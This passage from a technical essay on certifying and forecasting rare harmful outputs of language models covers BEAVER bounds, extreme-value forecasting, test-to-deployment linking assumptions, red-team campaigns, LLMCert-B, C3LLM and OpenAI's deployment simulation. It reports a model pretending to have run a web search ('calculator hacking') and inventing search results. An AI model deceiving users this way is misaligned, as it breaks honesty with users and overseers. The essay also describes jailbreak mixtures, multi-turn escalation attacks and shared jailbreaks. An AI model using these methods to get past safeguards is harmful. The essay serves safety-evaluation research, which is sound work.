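The gap between the bounds is the total probability still on the list. Both bounds are valid whenever the search stops, and the gap never widens.

BEAVER evaluates only finished responses, so it works with any deterministic judge, including a language model that always gives the same verdict on the same text. An earlier version could handle only violations that later text can't undo, and the project's website, Beaver, still lists that condition. According to the site, the bounds apply at temperature 1 with no restriction on which tokens the model may pick, so they don't cover a product with other settings.

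Wadhwa and colleagues prove that picking the most probable response first deals with every response more probable than a chosen tolerance in the fewest possible runs of the model. But a tolerance on each response doesn't limit the total probability of the responses that remain, since a million responses with a probability of one in a million each could account for all of the probability.

The upper bound is useful only if the model is predictable enough. If a model answers a request with the same 20-token refusal 99.95% of the time, BEAVER can follow that one sequence of tokens and show in about 21 runs that the query risk is at most 0.05%. Direct sampling would need thousands of responses to show the same bound, and only at 95% confidence.

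The search doesn't work for varied text. Suppose that every response has 100 tokens and that at each step the model picks the most likely token 90% of the time and one alternative 10% of the time. The most likely response then has a probability of only 0.003%. A search with a tolerance of 0.01% would never reach a finished response, and the bounds would stay at 0 and 1. Covering 99.9% of the probability would take more than 10^20 responses. Direct sampling could still bound the query risk at 0.1% with 2,995 clean responses, because the number of samples it needs doesn't depend on how many different responses are possible.

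Most of the results Wadhwa and colleagues report are, in effect, lower bounds on harm. They tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic text. They call a prompt risky if they can prove that the model violates the check more often than a set threshold, which is 10% by default on the website. Their method, BEAVER, identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. It also identified more than the method of Nazeri and colleagues. Wadhwa and colleagues correctly object that this method can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. BEAVER can show safety, but only where the harmless responses are few and probable.

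They also checked a random sample of adversarial prompts and concluded, at 95% confidence, that at least 42% of such prompts were risky for every model on every task. This combines a result that is certain for each prompt with a statistical one across prompts.

The number of prompts tested also limits any claim that few prompts are risky. Even if a tester knew that every tested prompt had a query risk of exactly zero, the harmful-output rate could still be 0.1%, because one prompt in 1,000 might always produce harmful output and the test might have missed all of them. Ruling that out takes 2,995 independent prompts, the same number needed when the tester samples only one response per prompt. Better methods for estimating a single prompt's risk can therefore reduce the number of responses needed, but not the number of prompts. Using fewer prompts requires an assumption about how risk is distributed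 among untested prompts.

### Forecasting from a test to a deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) make such an assumption in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measure the query risk of each prompt in a small test, then extrapolate from the highest values to the risks that a much larger set of prompts would reveal. A thousand failed jailbreaks may have very different query risks, and the pattern among the highest could suggest the highest risk among 100,000.

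The argument comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It goes as follows.

1. Convert each query risk q into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q), which rises with q and spreads out the very small risks.
2. Assume that the highest score in a large sample follows a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below ψ is exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)). The constants μ and β set its location and spread. Under fairly general conditions, the theory allows only three families of distribution for the highest value, and the Gumbel is one of them.
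3. For high scores, the share of prompts that score above ψ is then roughly e^(−(ψ − μ)/β), so the logarithm of that share is a straight line in ψ.
4. Fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test, and read off the score that only one prompt in n exceeds.

If one prompt in n has a query risk above q, then −log₁₀ q shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a risk above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a risk above one in 10,000. Then −log₁₀ q has fallen from 6 to 4, which is two-thirds of its earlier value. Multiplying by two-thirds three more times gives 2.67, 1.78 and 1.19. The forecast is that one prompt in 10,000 has a risk above 0.22%, one in 100,000 above 1.7%, and one in a million above 6.5%.

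Extreme value theory doesn't specify which of the three families applies. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with training scaling laws, where a model's error falls as a power of the compute used. They suggest that trying more prompts is a little like training for longer. They present this as intuition, and the case for the method rests on how accurate its predictions are.

### How accurate the forecasts were

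The main experiment used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. Jones and colleagues split these prompts into small test sets and large "deployment" sets and tried to predict the highest query risk in the deployment set. The models tested included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. To save computing, the researchers mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence per substance, which takes a single run of the model, instead of the probability of any harmful response.

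Forecasts for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, based on tests of 100 to 1,000, were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. With 900 test prompts and a deployment of 90,000, this rose to 86%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

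If the 72% and the average of 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. That minimum assumes the other 72% were all off by exactly a factor of ten.

The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. That is good for a forecast, but a 95% upper confidence bound may be too low only 5% of the time. Jones and colleagues provide no error margins and leave them to future work. A tester could multiply each forecast by a safety factor, but choosing that factor would require knowing how often the very large misses occur.

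The method did better on two other measures. The researchers predicted the share of prompts whose query risk was above a threshold, such as 50%, when few or none of the test prompts had crossed it. They used the probability of a single telling keyword, which is higher than that of a whole sentence. The average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of six, compared with 3.7 orders for the bell curve. They also used 1,000 test prompts to predict the chance of at least one harmful response in deployments of up to 500,000 prompts, with an average error of 1.3 orders. That chance was sometimes high even though no single prompt was very risky.

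A smaller experiment used real responses in place of the fixed sentence. The researchers drew 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 500 where harm was rarer, and checked them for the keyword. Forecasts of the highest query risk were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of 1.5. Using the highest risk in the test as the forecast gave an error of 0.47 orders. When no test prompt had a risk above 50% but a deployment prompt did, the forecast was also above 50% three times out of four. These results are encouraging, but they concern risks large enough to see in a few hundred responses, and a method for rare harm has to work with much smaller risks. Jones and colleagues and Angell and colleagues both point out that importance sampling could be used to estimate those.

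All the forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude, and all assumed that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Going from 1,000 test prompts to one day of the running example's traffic spans four orders of magnitude, and going to a year spans more than six. Jones and colleagues suggest that reaching billions of prompts takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

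### A test on unseen prompts

Angell and colleagues tested a related forecast in 2026. They divided their 7,725 paraphrases at random, with 30% for evaluation and 70% standing in for deployment. If F(t) is the share of evaluation prompts with a query risk of at most t, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a higher risk is

1 − F(t)^n.

They report that this matched the deployment prompts well at several thresholds.

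This checks sampling more than extrapolation, because the researchers used the observed shares directly instead of fitting an extreme value distribution. If no evaluation prompt has a risk above t, F(t) is 1 and the formula gives a zero chance of exceeding t for any number of new prompts. Jones and colleagues set out to predict risks higher than those already seen, which this method can't do.

The unseen prompts were also almost certainly all rewordings of requests in the evaluation set. Each request had 25 paraphrases, and the probability that a random split leaves all 25 out of the evaluation set is 0.7^25, or about one in 7,500. The test therefore shows that the estimates carry over to new wordings of known requests. Splitting by request would be a harder and more useful test, because it would show whether the estimates carry over to new requests.

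### Testing the tail assumption

The straight line is only one way to extrapolate from the data. In the worked example, the test gave two points, the risk exceeded by one prompt in 100 and the risk exceeded by one in 1,000. A bell curve for the scores or a power law can also pass through both points. Under the power law, the risk rises a hundredfold for each tenfold increase in prompts until it reaches 100%.

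| Risk exceeded by one prompt in | Gumbel line | Bell curve | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.22% | 0.14% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 0.7% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | 2.2% | 100% |

For a one-in-100,000 prompt, the curves' estimates range from harmful output in less than 1% of attempts to harmful output every time. The average rate of harmful output per query is about 1.3 in a million under the Gumbel line and 20 in a million under the power law.

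Even if a straight line is the right shape, a slope fitted to the ten highest values has a standard error of at least about a third of the slope. In the example, an error of that size would change the forecast for one prompt in a million from 6.5% to about 2% or 16%.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* assumes instead that query risks follow a beta distribution. It forecasts what happens when an attacker makes more attempts on the same requests, not when users send new ones. From 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the share of requests that would produce harmful output within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. This is good evidence for the beta distribution over a tenfold increase in attempts. But the result depends mainly on how many requests have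 a risk close to zero, since these take the most attempts to produce harmful output. It provides little evidence about the rare, very risky prompts that determine the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. The paper also warns that the fitted distribution describes one set of requests and may change with another.

A tester can check the tail assumption by fitting the line to a random 100 of the 1,000 test prompts and seeing whether it predicts the highest risks among the other 900. The tester can also refit the line using the top 5, 20 and 50 scores. If the forecast changes a lot between these fits, the test probably hasn't reached the part of the distribution where the line holds. A third check is to fit a general extreme value distribution, which includes all three families, and see whether the data favour the Gumbel.

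None of these checks can detect a separate class of prompts that the test missed. Suppose that one prompt in 50,000 contains a phrase that always gets past the safety training, while the rest follow the Gumbel line perfectly. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of missing every such prompt. In that case, the line would pass every check, and the tester would forecast a risk of 1.7% at one prompt in 100,000, when the true figure is 100%.

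## Carrying a bound from test prompts to deployed traffic

The bounds so far apply to prompts drawn from the test distribution, but users write their own prompts. To make a claim about deployed traffic, a developer needs a linking assumption, which states how the test prompts relate to the prompts users write. Without one, a test that finds no harmful output, however large, is compatible with any rate of harmful output after release.

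### A clean test and a harmful deployment

Kaur proves this in a few lines by considering a model that always produces harmful output on prompts in a set A and never on any other prompt.

1. The harmful-output rate in the test is then the probability that a test prompt falls in A.
2. The harmful-output rate in deployment is the probability that a user's prompt falls in A.
3. Without a linking assumption, the first probability can be close to 0 while the second is close to 1.

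In the running example, suppose that A contains one test prompt in a million but half of all deployed prompts. A test with 2,995 trials has a 99.7% chance of finding no failures. The resulting certificate is correct for the test distribution, even though half of the responses that users receive are harmful. A larger test doesn't solve the problem, because A could be even rarer in the test distribution or missing from it.

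If every test prompt is in English and the model's safety training fails in a language that 1% of users write in, the test can't detect the failure.

### The likelihood-ratio bound

The simplest useful assumption limits how much more common any prompt can be in deployment than in the test. Write T(x) for the probability of prompt x in the test, D(x) for its probability in deployment, and q(x) for its query risk. Suppose that D(x) ≤ M × T(x) for every prompt, where M is a fixed ratio. Then

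deployed rate = Σ D(x) q(x) ≤ M × Σ T(x) q(x) = M × test rate.

A developer who accepts M = 2 must show a test rate of at most 0.05% to meet the 0.1% limit, which takes 5,990 clean trials. With M = 10, the test rate must be at most 0.01%, which takes 29,956 clean trials.

M is infinite if one deployed prompt could never appear in the test. A developer can allow for this by assuming the ratio holds for all but a share ε of deployed traffic and treating that share as entirely harmful. The deployed rate is then at most M × test rate + ε. For a limit of 0.1%, the test must cover more than 99.9% of traffic. If it misses 0.05%, a developer with M = 2 needs 11,982 clean trials.

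Nobody can measure the ratio for individual prompts, since most long prompts occur only once. Developers can instead sort prompts into kinds, such as coding questions or requests for weapons instructions, and compare how common each kind is in deployment and in the test. The same bound holds if no kind is more than M times as common in deployment as in the test, and if the model is as safe on deployed prompts of each kind as on test prompts of that kind. The second condition is another linking assumption, and it is a demanding one for misuse.

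### Ordinary and misuse traffic

Suppose that 99% of a service's prompts are ordinary and 1% are attempts at misuse. The tester samples each group separately and splits the 5% error equally between them. With no failures in 72 misuse prompts, the upper bound on the misuse rate is 5%. With none in about 7,300 ordinary prompts, the upper bound on the ordinary rate is 0.05%. The bound for the whole service is

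0.99 × 0.05% + 0.01 × 5% ≈ 0.1%,

so the model just meets the limit.

If misuse traffic then doubles to 2%, the bound rises to about 0.15% and the certificate fails, though the model hasn't changed. A certificate for a mixture of traffic therefore has to state the largest misuse share it covers.

Splitting the error also makes the bound looser than necessary here. It allows for both a misuse rate of 5% and an ordinary rate of 0.05%, but a model with both rates would produce no harmful output in either test only about 0.06% of the time. The tester can pool the two groups and apply the likelihood-ratio bound instead. The pooled test has about 7,375 prompts and no harmful outputs, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.041%. Misuse prompts make up 0.98% of the pooled test, so if they make up 2% of deployed traffic, M is about 2.

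| Misuse share of deployed traffic | Bound with split error | Bound from the pooled test and M |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.08% | 0.04% |
| 1% | 0.10% | 0.04% |
| 2% | 0.15% | 0.08% |
| 5% | 0.30% | 0.21% |

Pooling gives a loose bound when the failures are concentrated in the misuse group. Suppose the tester sees 10 failures in 1,000 misuse prompts and none in 5,000 ordinary ones, and misuse makes up 1% of traffic. Bounding each group separately gives an overall bound of 0.09%, which meets the limit. Pooling gives 0.34%, because it treats the failures as if they could have come from either group. The tester has to choose one method before the test.

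Both methods assume that the misuse prompts in the test resemble real misuse. If the 72 prompts are plain requests, but a tenth of real misusers have a jailbreak that always works, the model produces harmful output in response to at least 10% of real misuse. If misuse makes up 1% of traffic, these jailbreaks alone bring harmful output to the 0.1% limit.

### Red-team success rates and deployed rates

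A red team's success rate is usually far higher than the harmful-output rate in deployment, because red teams send only difficult prompts. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI says it built its benchmarks around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI gave a similar warning about interpreting results from deliberately difficult environments when it tested Anthropic's Claude 4 models.

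Testing a new model on prompts that earlier models failed can also make it look better than it is. Some of those failures happened by chance or were peculiar to the old models, so a new model with the same overall failure rate would tend to fail less often on these prompts than the old models did.

A developer can correct for the difficulty of a test by weighting each kind of request by how common it is. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail proportions. They propose multiplying the share of benchmark requests that a model does not refuse by how common that kind of request is in real conversations. They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

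| Category | Benchmark requests not refused | Share of WildChat | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 0.001% |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 0.007% |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 0.15% |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 0.90% |

The last column is recalculated from the other two. Yu and colleagues report about 1.15% for violence and 0.12% for sexual content, which are the values you get by swapping the two prevalences. If the prevalences in the table are right, sexual content, not violence, is the largest source of exposure.

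The non-refusal rates differ by a factor of about nine and the products by a factor of about 800, so prevalence matters. But the products are not harmful-output rates, because a model can respond to a dangerous request without giving a harmful answer. A benchmark request about violence may also be much more or less likely to get a harmful answer than a typical WildChat request about violence. The method gives a point estimate, but a certificate would need an upper bound on both factors.

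Red-team rates can also be too low. *Intent Laundering* (2026) argues that AdvBench and HarmBench overuse openly incriminating phrases that even minimally skilled bad actors rarely write. A model could learn to refuse those phrases and still help someone who asks more carefully. Real attackers may also have more time than the red team, or jailbreaks invented after the test.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* points out that a red team's success rate also depends on how the tester combines repeated attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the success rate is 1% when the tester counts single attempts and 63% when the tester counts a request as successful if any of 100 attempts succeeds. Neither figure is the rate in deployment unless users have the same goals and persistence as the testers.

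### The distance between benchmarks and chat logs

To see how much two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, differ from ordinary use, Kaur compared them with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity with word frequencies and with sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces to represent meaning. On both measures, benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries.

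| Measure | Benchmark prompts with each other | Benchmark prompts with real queries |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.18 | 0.057 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.19 | 0.055 |

Two measures of the distance between whole distributions also separated the benchmarks from the real queries (by 0.014 to 0.020), but by no more than they separated AdvBench from HarmBench (0.014 to 0.022). Kaur describes the benchmarks as covering a narrow, partly redundant region. The similarity scores support "narrow", but the distances are weak evidence for "redundant", since two redundant benchmarks should be closer to each other than to ordinary chat.

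None of these measurements gives a value for M. An average similarity can't show whether some small group of prompts is 1,000 times as common in use as in the test, and that group could contain most of the model's failures.

The comparison also leaves out attackers. LMSYS-Chat-1M represents ordinary use, while deployed traffic also includes deliberate attacks, some encoded, disguised as role-play or spread over several languages. Kaur points out that an adversarial benchmark could be far from ordinary use and close to real attacks, as its designers intend. Testing this would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none that is public. Kaur thinks building one would be a better use of effort than enlarging the existing benchmarks. I agree, because the misuse term in the mixture can't be bounded without some idea of what misuse looks like.

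### Users who try again

At a rate of 0.1% per attempt, a user who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Limiting that chance to 5% would require a rate of about 0.005% per attempt, and verifying that rate takes about 58,400 trials with no successes.

The 63% chance applies when every attempt carries the same risk. A user who repeats one randomly chosen prompt 1,000 times may have a much lower chance. Only one such user in 1,000 would succeed against the model described earlier, which always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest. For users who only repeat a prompt, 63% is the highest possible chance of success at an average failure rate of 0.1%. Users who reword their requests can exceed 63%, since rewording can raise the query risk by several orders of magnitude.

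Users also learn jailbreaks from each other. Suppose a jailbreak that always works appears in one request in a million when the developer designs the test. Someone then publishes it, and it becomes 2,000 times as common, appearing in one request in 500. The harmful-output rate is now at least 0.2%, twice the limit. A developer can't rule this out by measuring traffic before release, because the release gives people a reason to search for jailbreaks.

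### Adaptive campaigns as trials

A fixed list of prompts can't represent a user who changes tactics after each refusal. An expert red-teamer can, but a whole campaign counts as one trial. Kaur counts a second campaign as an independent trial only if it starts afresh, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over from the first.

Because each campaign counts as only one trial, establishing an upper bound this way takes many messages. To show that a campaign succeeds at most 5% of the time, a tester needs 59 independent campaigns with no success. If each campaign contains 100 messages, a tester who wrongly counted all 5,900 messages as trials would report an upper bound of 0.05%, a hundredth of the correct figure.

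A failed campaign can still be strong evidence if it would probably have succeeded against an unsafe model. Kaur writes q₁ for the chance that a campaign draws harmful output from an unsafe model and q₀ for the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. If n campaigns all fail, they multiply the odds that the model is unsafe by

Λ = [ (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀) ]^n.

| q₁ | q₀ | Failed campaigns | Λ |
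|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 10% | 2 | 0.012 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 90% | any number | 1 |

These rates are illustrative. If a skilled team breaks nearly every model, safe or not, then breaking a particular model provides little information about whether that model is safe. The team's high success rate is therefore a poor measure of how useful its tests are.

Kaur calculates that one failed campaign of the kind in the first row provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts used to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. The arithmetic is right, but the two results are interchangeable only if they concern the same two hypotheses. It is hard to imagine a campaign that succeeds 90% of the time against a model with a 0.1% harm rate but only 10% of the time against one with a 0.05% rate. Campaigns are more useful for distinguishing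 models that differ greatly under attack, and they don't bound the rate per response.

To estimate q₁, the tester needs a positive control, a reference model known to be capable of the harm. If the tester can't get harmful output from that model, failing to get it from the candidate is not evidence that the candidate is safe. Laboratories often build such models, according to Kaur, but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them.

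A small control experiment leaves a lot of uncertainty about q₁. If 9 out of 10 campaigns succeed against the reference model, the 95% lower bound on q₁ is only 61%. With q₀ at 10%, a failed campaign against the candidate gives Λ = 0.44 using that bound, compared with 0.11 using the observed 90%. The control can also be misleading if the candidate behaves more cautiously when it recognises a test. Measuring q₀ is harder than measuring q₁ because the tester needs a model already known to be acceptable. If the tester has only an upper bound on q₀, using it gives a cautious value of Λ.

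### LLMCert-B

Some researchers avoid the problem of unknown traffic by certifying a model over a family of prompts that they specify. A program generates the prompts at random, so the trials are independent draws from a known distribution and the Clopper-Pearson bound applies exactly. But relating that distribution to the prompts users send is difficult.

*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2024) does this for bias with LLMCert-B. The method starts from sets of prompts that differ only in the demographic group mentioned, such as the same sentence about a profession with a man or a woman as its subject. In each trial, it attaches one random prefix to every prompt in a set and passes the model's responses to a bias detector. The trial counts as a failure if the detector finds a biased difference between the responses.

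The prefixes came from three distributions:

- random strings of tokens;
- mixtures of jailbreaks, which insert instructions from several known jailbreaks into one main jailbreak and replace a few tokens at random;
- a known jailbreak with random noise added to its internal numerical representation, which requires access to the model's weights.

The researchers drew 50 prefixes for each certificate and computed a two-sided 95% interval for the probability of an unbiased result. The table gives the average intervals over 250 prompt sets about professions.

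| Model | Unbiased, no prefix | Unbiased, main jailbreak | Certified interval, jailbreak mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 41.0% | 22–42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 44–67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 74.1% | 60–83% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 80–96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 92–100% |

GPT-4 was almost always unbiased with the main jailbreak, but noticeably less so with random variants of it. A test with one fixed jailbreak would have missed this weakness. Some of the good results came from refusals, which the detector counted as unbiased.

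Each certificate covers one set of prompts and one distribution of prefixes. Chaudhary and colleagues call it a local specification of average behaviour, so it doesn't bound the effect of the worst prefix or cover other prompts, instructions placed after the prompt, or longer conversations. The bias detector agreed with human judgments in only 76% of cases, and the intervals don't account for its errors. For the profession prompts, each model has 250 certificates for each type of prefix, and a 5% error rate allows about 12 of those to be wrong.

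### C3LLM and multi-turn conversations

A user can also work up to a dangerous request through questions that each look innocent. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) certified models over such conversations with a method called C3LLM. They took 68 dangerous requests from HarmBench, 28 about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime, and generated 100 related but less harmful questions for each. They then built a graph by linking questions that were similar in meaning but not near-duplicates.

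Each trial is a conversation of five questions, and it is a failure if any of the five responses reveals the dangerous information. The program chooses the questions in one of four ways:

- at random, with a 20% chance of a jailbreak before each question;
- along a path of linked questions;
- along a path that ends with a question close to the dangerous request;
- adaptively, tending to move closer to the dangerous request after an answer and further away after a refusal.

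In the adaptive version, later questions depend on earlier responses, but each conversation starts afresh. The conversations are therefore independent trials, which Kaur requires campaigns to be. A program can also repeat them far more cheaply than a human expert could.

Wang and colleagues sampled 50 conversations for each request and sampling method and used GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the median lower and upper ends of their 95% intervals for the cybercrime requests.

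| Model | Random with jailbreaks | Path | Path ending near the request | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7% | 0–11% | 0–11% | 0–7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21% | 12–37% | 20–47% | 20–47% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9–31% | 23–51% | 31–60% | 32–61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37–66% | 26–55% | 43–72% | 39–68% |
| Mistral Large | 65–89% | 40–69% | 53–81% | 57–83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94% | 47–75% | 54–81% | 54–81% |

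The order of the questions mattered most for some of the safer models. Claude Sonnet 4 rarely failed when the questions were random, even with jailbreaks, but its median lower bound rose from 3% to 20% when the conversation led towards the dangerous request. The adaptive method had almost no advantage over a path with a suitable ending, so it probably imitates a skilled attacker poorly. On chemical and biological requests, Claude Sonnet 4 had a median interval of 0–11% with all four methods. Longer conversations generally raised the bounds, though they made little difference for gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Large.

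Wang and colleagues also compared their results with sending each question alone. For Claude Sonnet 4 and cybercrime, the certified lower bound was more than five percentage points above the single-question rate in 95 of the 160 combinations of request and sampling method. Some of this gap arises because a conversation gives the model five chances to fail. Five independent questions with a 10% risk each would produce at least one failure 41% of the time. Fixed sequences of five questions are a fairer baseline, and the lower bound exceeded their rate by more than five percentage points in only 16 combinations. The researchers acknowledge that neither baseline is directly comparable.

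The lower bounds show convincingly that several models were unsafe on these conversations, at least by the judge's verdicts. The upper bounds are much less useful for showing safety. With 50 conversations and no failures, the upper end of the interval is 7.1%, which is 71 times the 0.1% limit in the running example. Neither LLMCert-B nor C3LLM could certify that limit at this sample size, even for a model that never fails.

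A C3LLM certificate covers only conversations its program could generate, with the probabilities the program assigns to them. It doesn't cover a sixth question, a question outside the set of 100, or a person with a better strategy. Wang and colleagues write that an interval of 40% to 60% implies that at least 40% of the possible sequences can cause harm, but this follows only if every sequence is equally likely. Along a path, some sequences are more likely than others, so a small share could account for most of the failures.

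To use such a certificate for deployed traffic, a developer would have to estimate how common these conversations are and assume that real attackers choose their questions the same way the program does. If these conversations made up 0.1% of the total and at most 47% of them produced harmful output, they would add at most 0.047 percentage points to the share of conversations with harmful output. Attackers who succeeded more often than the program could add more than this, and the certificate does not limit how much more.

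## Forecasting the deployed rate and checking it after release

A developer that already runs an older model can predict future traffic better from people's conversations with that model than from any benchmark. It can replay those conversations with the candidate model to forecast the harmful-output rate, then measure the actual rate after release. OpenAI has done both and published the gaps between the forecast and measured rates. Some gaps were far too large for sampling error to explain, so a certificate based on replayed traffic needs an extra margin before release and regular audits afterwards.

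### Deployment simulation

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call OpenAI's method deployment simulation. It has five steps.

1. Pick user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and discard the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next response.
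3. Search the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grader for each kind of misbehaviour, in this case a prompt to another language model. The share of responses it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model, and compare.

The prefixes are a random sample of real use, so the linking assumption is much easier to believe than it is for a benchmark. It still requires that use after release resemble use shortly before it, and that the simulation resemble the product. The same graders produce both the forecast and the rate measured after release, so a good match shows that the simulation is accurate but doesn't show whether the graders are.

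Each simulation stops after one response, so it does not include users rewording a refused request. The earlier replies in the conversation also come from the old model. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in preliminary experiments.

They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026: the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as harassment or sexual content, and most of the others were types of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search.

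### How accurate the forecasts were

Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), the forecast and realised rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds because the rates ranged from about one to several hundred per 100,000 responses, and any method that distinguished common categories from rare ones would score well over that range.

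Predicting whether a category would become more or less common is a harder test. The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual benchmark, which consists of prompts that drew bad responses from earlier models. In the 13 comparable cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92%) and the benchmark 7 times (54%). Three of the benchmark's six misses were ties, because neither the old nor the new model had failed on any of the benchmark's extremism prompts. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the benchmark in 7.

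A much simpler forecast is that the rate will stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in only 3 of the other 9. A developer doesn't know in advance which categories will change that much, so they can't limit the simulation to the categories where it works best.

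The researchers registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April 2026, after the release but before looking at the outcomes. The figures above use the new forecasts, with two errors corrected later. The original forecasts, the only ones made entirely before release, did not significantly beat the previous model's rate (p = 0.64) or the benchmark (p = 0.13).

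The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the realised rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If the forecast used around 200,000 conversations, the size of the GPT-5.2 sample, it was based on about three flagged responses. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound for three in 200,000 is 3.9 per 100,000, and the realised rate was nine times that.

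A smaller miss matters more for the running example because it crosses the 0.1% limit. The forecast for disallowed sexual content was 0.092%, and the realised rate was 0.110%. With 200,000 responses, the upper bound on the simulated rate would have been about 0.104%, so a tester using the bound would have narrowly rejected the model. A tester using only the forecast would have passed it.

### Why the forecasts missed

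Williams and colleagues split each error into two parts by running GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment, once these existed.

- The gap between that simulation and GPT-5.4's real rate shows how far the simulated environment differs from the product.
- The gap between that simulation and the original forecast shows the effect of using GPT-5.2's conversations in place of GPT-5.4's.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated simulated responses differently from the live product, and say they have since fixed this. Errors from the simulation and from changes in users' prompts can also cancel out. If the simulation halves a rate and the change in prompts doubles it, the forecast looks perfect, and fixing only one of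 the problems makes the forecast worse.

Simulation is harder when the model uses tools, because the result of a command depends on files and services outside the conversation. For coding agents, the researchers had a second language model invent the tools' replies. When this model had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool replies and read-only network services, another model mistook the resulting records for real ones 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without that access, the figure was 11.6%.

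The forecasts also leave out a lot of traffic. The samples exclude Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, developers using the API (the interface for other companies' software), and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models. People who want harmful output may well prefer some of these routes. If the excluded traffic made up 40% of responses and had a harmful-output rate of 0.2%, and the remaining traffic had a rate of 0.04%, the overall rate would be 0.104%.

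Searching real conversations also cannot reliably detect very rare behaviour. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers searched about 700,000 conversations for new kinds of misalignment and found none. They assumed that the search would catch any kind that occurred at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds to find. To keep the total chance of a miss at 5%, each kind can have a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times, which requires an expected count of 20. The detection threshold is therefore 20 in 700,000, or about 0.003%. At 10 million responses a day, a behaviour just below that threshold could occur almost 290 times a day. There is also little evidence that the search is this sensitive. Run on earlier data, it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that behaviour was fairly common.

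OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the lowest rate that can be forecast as one in 200,000 messages.

### A safety factor for the forecast

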